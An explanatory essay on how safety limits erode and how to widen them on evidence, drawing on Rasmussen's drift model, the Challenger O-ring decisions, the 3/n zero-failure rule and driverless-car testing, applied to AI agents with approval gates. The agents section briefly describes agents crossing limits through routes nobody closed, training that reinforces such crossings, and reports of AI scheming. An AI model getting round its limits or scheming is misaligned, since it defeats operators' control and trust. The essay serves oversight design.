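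Limits may be in the wrong place because designers set them for average performance, made a wrong assumption or left out a quantity that matters. Limits on pilots' duty hours, for example, do not guarantee that a pilot is alert. Sometimes there is no limit. People in aviation told the Foundation that it was unclear whether an airport should close a runway for inspection after a reported bird strike or just inform the next crew.

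Crews also learn the wrong lesson from these cases. A crew that exceeds the speed limit on the long runway without harm may conclude that the limit is too strict. If the crew does the same on the short, wet runway, the aircraft gets closer to the outer line, and the crew has no experience that would help them recognize the danger.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, wanted to explain why organisations with good rules still move towards accidents. He pictured their work as a point moving in a space with three edges. At one edge the company goes bankrupt, at another the staff have more work than they can do, and at the third the operation stops being safe. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do it. Both pressures move the work towards the unsafe edge.

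Limits can erode without anyone choosing to be less safe. Conditions vary from day to day, so people try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and keep the ones that save money or effort. He analysed the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment, lorries carried excess loads, the ferry took too many passengers, and managers added time pressure. Each group was improving its own part of the business, and none could see how little stability the others' decisions had left the ferry.

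The model has no units, so it can't predict how fast a particular company will drift. It is also easy to apply after an accident, since investigators can nearly always find some pressure on costs. Drift isn't inevitable, since twin-engine airliners have crossed oceans for four decades with a good safety record, despite working in a very competitive industry. Regulators measure the rate of engine shutdowns on these aircraft and act when it rises.

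Rasmussen thought that adding margin would often fail, because people adapt and use it up. If better brakes lead drivers to follow the car in front more closely, the spare distance disappears. Safety campaigns counter this drift only while somebody keeps running them. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it, and suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that decays unpredictably. This is convincing for a rejected take-off, where crews know V1 and can practise in a simulator, but much less so where one crossing is final and nobody can rehearse it.

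### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters had leaked hot gas. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and the designers had expected the hot gas never to touch them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* records how NASA and the manufacturer, Thiokol, came to accept more and more damage (depths are in thousandths of an inch):

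| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burns away 53 from a main ring on the second flight | The next flight's readiness review leaves it out |
| March 1984 | Analysis predicts at most 90. A test ring with 95 cut away still seals | NASA calls the erosion acceptable and keeps flying |
| April 1985 | Gas burns away 171 in a nozzle joint, where the latest analysis had predicted at most 70 | NASA restricts further launches, then waives the restriction six times in a row |

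The design had allowed for no erosion, but later reviewers compared new damage with what earlier reviewers had accepted. Small increases can then add up to a large one. A team that accepts 5 percent more damage at each review will tolerate nearly twice the original amount after 14 reviews.

The margin also depended on which numbers a manager chose. In 1984 it was about 5 percent, because the predicted O-ring erosion was 90 thousandths of an inch and the rings had been tested to 95. A NASA manager later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the 53 thousandths of erosion seen in that type of joint with a later test in which a ring sealed with 125 thousandths removed.

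The backup ring could fail for the same reason as the main one. Tests showed that the joint bent open as pressure rose, and that above about 40 percent of the maximum pressure the backup might not seal. NASA formally stopped counting it as a backup in December 1982, but a review in February 1985 still accepted the risk partly because of "redundancy".

Before *Challenger*'s last launch, managers looked at how temperature had affected the O-rings, but they considered only the flights with damage, which showed no pattern. Across all 24 earlier flights, damage occurred on three of the 20 launched at 66°F or warmer and on all four launched at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The coldest of these launches was at 53°F, and Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching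 below that temperature. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know this. *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any earlier flight, so NASA widened its envelope in the direction that its own data suggested was dangerous.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagrees. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that nobody was gambling, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that the shuttle was safe. She calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. In *System Effects*, she explains that the warnings were mixed, since a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none. Other warnings looked like one-off events, and eventually damage became so common that it seemed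 to show the boosters were working as predicted.

Vaughan's account fits the early years better, when engineers ran tests and believed the results. It also implies a harder problem, because even honest and careful people can let limits erode. By 1985, though, the damage was more than twice the maximum the model predicted. Engineers couldn't use a model that wrong to claim they understood the risk, so Feynman's description seems fair from then on.

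After the accident, NASA set up a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the Commission had recommended. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they checked. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* was lost after foam, which had also been hitting shuttles for years, struck it during launch.

### Whether agents drift too

People who supervise software agents can drift in the way Vaughan describes. In an essay summarised by Willison (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies relax their checks because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. The testers who blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on are a small, measured example of this drift.

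A model with fixed parameters does not take more risks because a shortcut worked in an earlier run, unless the product stores memories or the developer trains the model on the results. But an agent may get past a limit without months of drift, because in a single run it can try many routes to its goal and find one that nobody thought to close, such as the forgotten token at PocketOS.

Training is closer to Rasmussen's model because it makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If an agent scores well by crossing a limit and the developer doesn't notice, further training can make the crossing more common. Rasmussen's favourite remedy, making the boundary visible, works badly for agents. Stating a limit in an agent's instructions doesn't enforce it, so the developer has to enforce it and count attempts to cross it.

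There is little good data on whether such attempts are becoming more common. Common Dreams reports a study that collected nearly 700 cases of apparent scheming by AI systems from users' posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026, with a nearly fivefold increase over the period. More people were probably using agents by March, and more of them knew what to look for, so the increase could have happened without any change in the models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it draws attention away from the companies that should have set safe limits. This is a useful correction because operators can inspect and change those limits.

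A record of safe actions is evidence about one model with particular instructions, tools and tasks. If the developer replaces the model, the new one may fail differently, so the count of safe actions starts again from zero. Replaying old tasks on the new model in a simulation will catch some regressions, but a simulation is not the live system. The operator should therefore keep the narrower limit until the new model has built up its own record.

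### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 irreversible actions without an error. Its true error rate may be zero, but it may also have been lucky. If each action goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

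Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, solves this by taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The result is

*p ≈ 3/n*

Surgeons have used the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded those who reported no complications that their patients might still face a risk of up to 3/*n*, and recommended the formula for more than 30 patients. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, it gives:

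| Clean actions so far | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 a day |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 1 a month |

One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. An agent with one error in 1,000 actions could have a true error rate as high as 0.47 percent, and would need nearly 600 more error-free actions to bring the bound back to 0.3 percent.

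The rule assumes independent trials, but an agent's actions often aren't independent. If the agent paid 20 invoices for each of 50 customers, and any misunderstanding would have affected all 20 of a customer's invoices, the company has closer to 50 trials than 1,000. With 50 trials, the bound is 6 percent.

A second mistake is to count only the harm that got through. Suppose an agent proposes 1,020 actions, and a reviewer at an approval gate blocks the 20 bad ones and approves the other 1,000. The record of completed actions is clean, but the agent's error rate is about 2 percent. That record reflects the agent and the reviewer together, so it doesn't justify removing the gate.

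The rule can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. If an agent has done three kinds of task 1,000 times each without an error, adding the three bounds of 0.3 percent gives 0.9 percent for a job that uses all three. Treating the 3,000 actions as one body of evidence gives a bound of 0.3 percent for the sum of the three error rates.

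Operators also usually know something about the failure rate before they start counting live actions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, considers how to include such knowledge in the estimate. Including it is reasonable, but if a low estimate rests mainly on laboratory tests, the operator should say so, because 1,000 live actions then contribute little to it.

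### Proving a driverless car safe

The same arithmetic once seemed to make it impossible to prove driverless cars safe. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. In the report's example, quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016).

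By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million driverless miles, nearly 100 times that total. Even with no deaths, that distance would only show that the death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. The company has stronger evidence on serious injuries, which are common enough to allow a comparison with human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety before release, and nothing since has refuted them. Instead, companies released cars in small areas at low speeds and collected most of their miles in service. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, but would put 10,000 unproven cars on the road. A limited domain lets a company gather evidence while exposing fewer people to its mistakes. The evidence is imperfect, since Waymo changed its software and its domain while collecting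 it.

### Rules for widening a limit

Test pilots face this problem with every new aircraft. At high speed, airflow can amplify a wing's vibration until the wing breaks. Engineers call this flutter. Test teams therefore raise the speed in steps. Flutter begins when damping, the rate at which the vibration dies away, falls to zero, so at each step they shake the wing slightly and measure the damping.

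Suppose a team has decided not to fly at any speed where it expects damping below 3 percent, and gets these (invented) results:

| Speed | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 325 knots | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 350 knots | 4.3% | 3.6% |

The wing is still safe at 350 knots. But damping fell by 1.4 percentage points in the last step, and another drop that size would leave it at 2.2 percent at 375 knots. The team should stop and correct its model. NASA had a similar mismatch between prediction and measurement in April 1985 and kept launching.

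Four rules follow from these cases:

1. *Widen one dimension at a time.* If a team raises speed and altitude together and the aircraft shakes, it won't know which caused the problem. Dimensions interact, as on the short, wet runway with a tailwind, so a combination of two new limits needs a test of its own.
2. *State the threshold beforehand.* A team that chooses the standard after seeing the result will tend to choose one that the result meets.
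3. *Use evidence from inside the present limit,* preferably from close to its edge, and check that it matches predictions.
4. *Set a trigger that narrows the limit again,* and decide in advance what will happen when it is reached.

Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. The agent issues about 1,000 refunds a month, and the company wants to raise the limit to $100. It will tolerate at most one wrong refund in 1,000, so it needs 3,000 refunds without an error, which takes about three months. Someone has to check them, paying most attention to refunds of $40 to $50 because a $5 refund may be much simpler. The company should not change the model or add another country during the trial.

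The company also has to decide what it will do if the trial fails. An agent that averages one error in 1,000 refunds has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company restarts the count after every failure, the chance that this agent passes at least one of ten trials is about 40 percent. Under a rule that allows no errors, even an agent with half the tolerated error rate would pass only 22 percent of the time. Allowing one error in a trial of about 4,750 refunds gives the same assurance and lets that better agent pass about 31 percent of the time, but the company has to choose this rule before the trial starts.

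The company might set a trigger that returns the limit to $50 after two wrong refunds in a month. With a true error rate of 0.05 percent, this would happen by chance in about 9 percent of months. If an unnoticed change raised the rate to 0.5 percent, the limit would drop within a month 96 percent of the time. Software should lower the limit automatically, and someone with no stake in the schedule should decide when to raise it. NASA's restriction after April 1985 had the opposite default, since each waiver let the next launch go ahead.

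Flight testing is an easier case than software because damping usually changes gradually with speed. There may be no comparable warning between a $50 refund and a $100 one, or between one version of a model and the next. Steps should therefore be small enough that the company could recover if any one proved to be a mistake.

### The pressure to repair

A limit that makes a hazard tolerable may also remove the pressure to repair it. Vaughan told the documentary producer Retro Report that NASA's engineers had started work on the O-ring problem but weren't rushing, because no seal had failed completely. The paperwork made this worse. In December 1985 an engineering director at NASA wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more, and Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem while its engineers were still looking for a solution. A Thiokol engineer told the Rogers Commission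 that he had requested the closure "because I was asked to do it". NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the Challenger launch.

Serious risks in the V-22 program have stayed open for a decade, which suggests that this wasn't peculiar to NASA. Inconvenience alone also seems not to be enough pressure to get such risks fixed quickly. The 30-minute limit has kept the Navy from using its Ospreys fully, yet the last new gearboxes aren't due until 2033.

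But the objection is a poor reason to do without limits, because the operation would then have to stop or continue unprotected, and continuing unprotected is worse for everyone exposed. A better response is to give a temporary limit an expiry date, after which the operation stops or narrows unless a named person extends the limit and publishes the reason. Managers can still extend it repeatedly, as NASA did with its waivers, so each extension should need approval from someone more senior than the last approver. An expiry date makes sense only where a repair exists. Engineers have no repair that would rule out engine failure, so the limit on twin-engine flight needs regular review instead.
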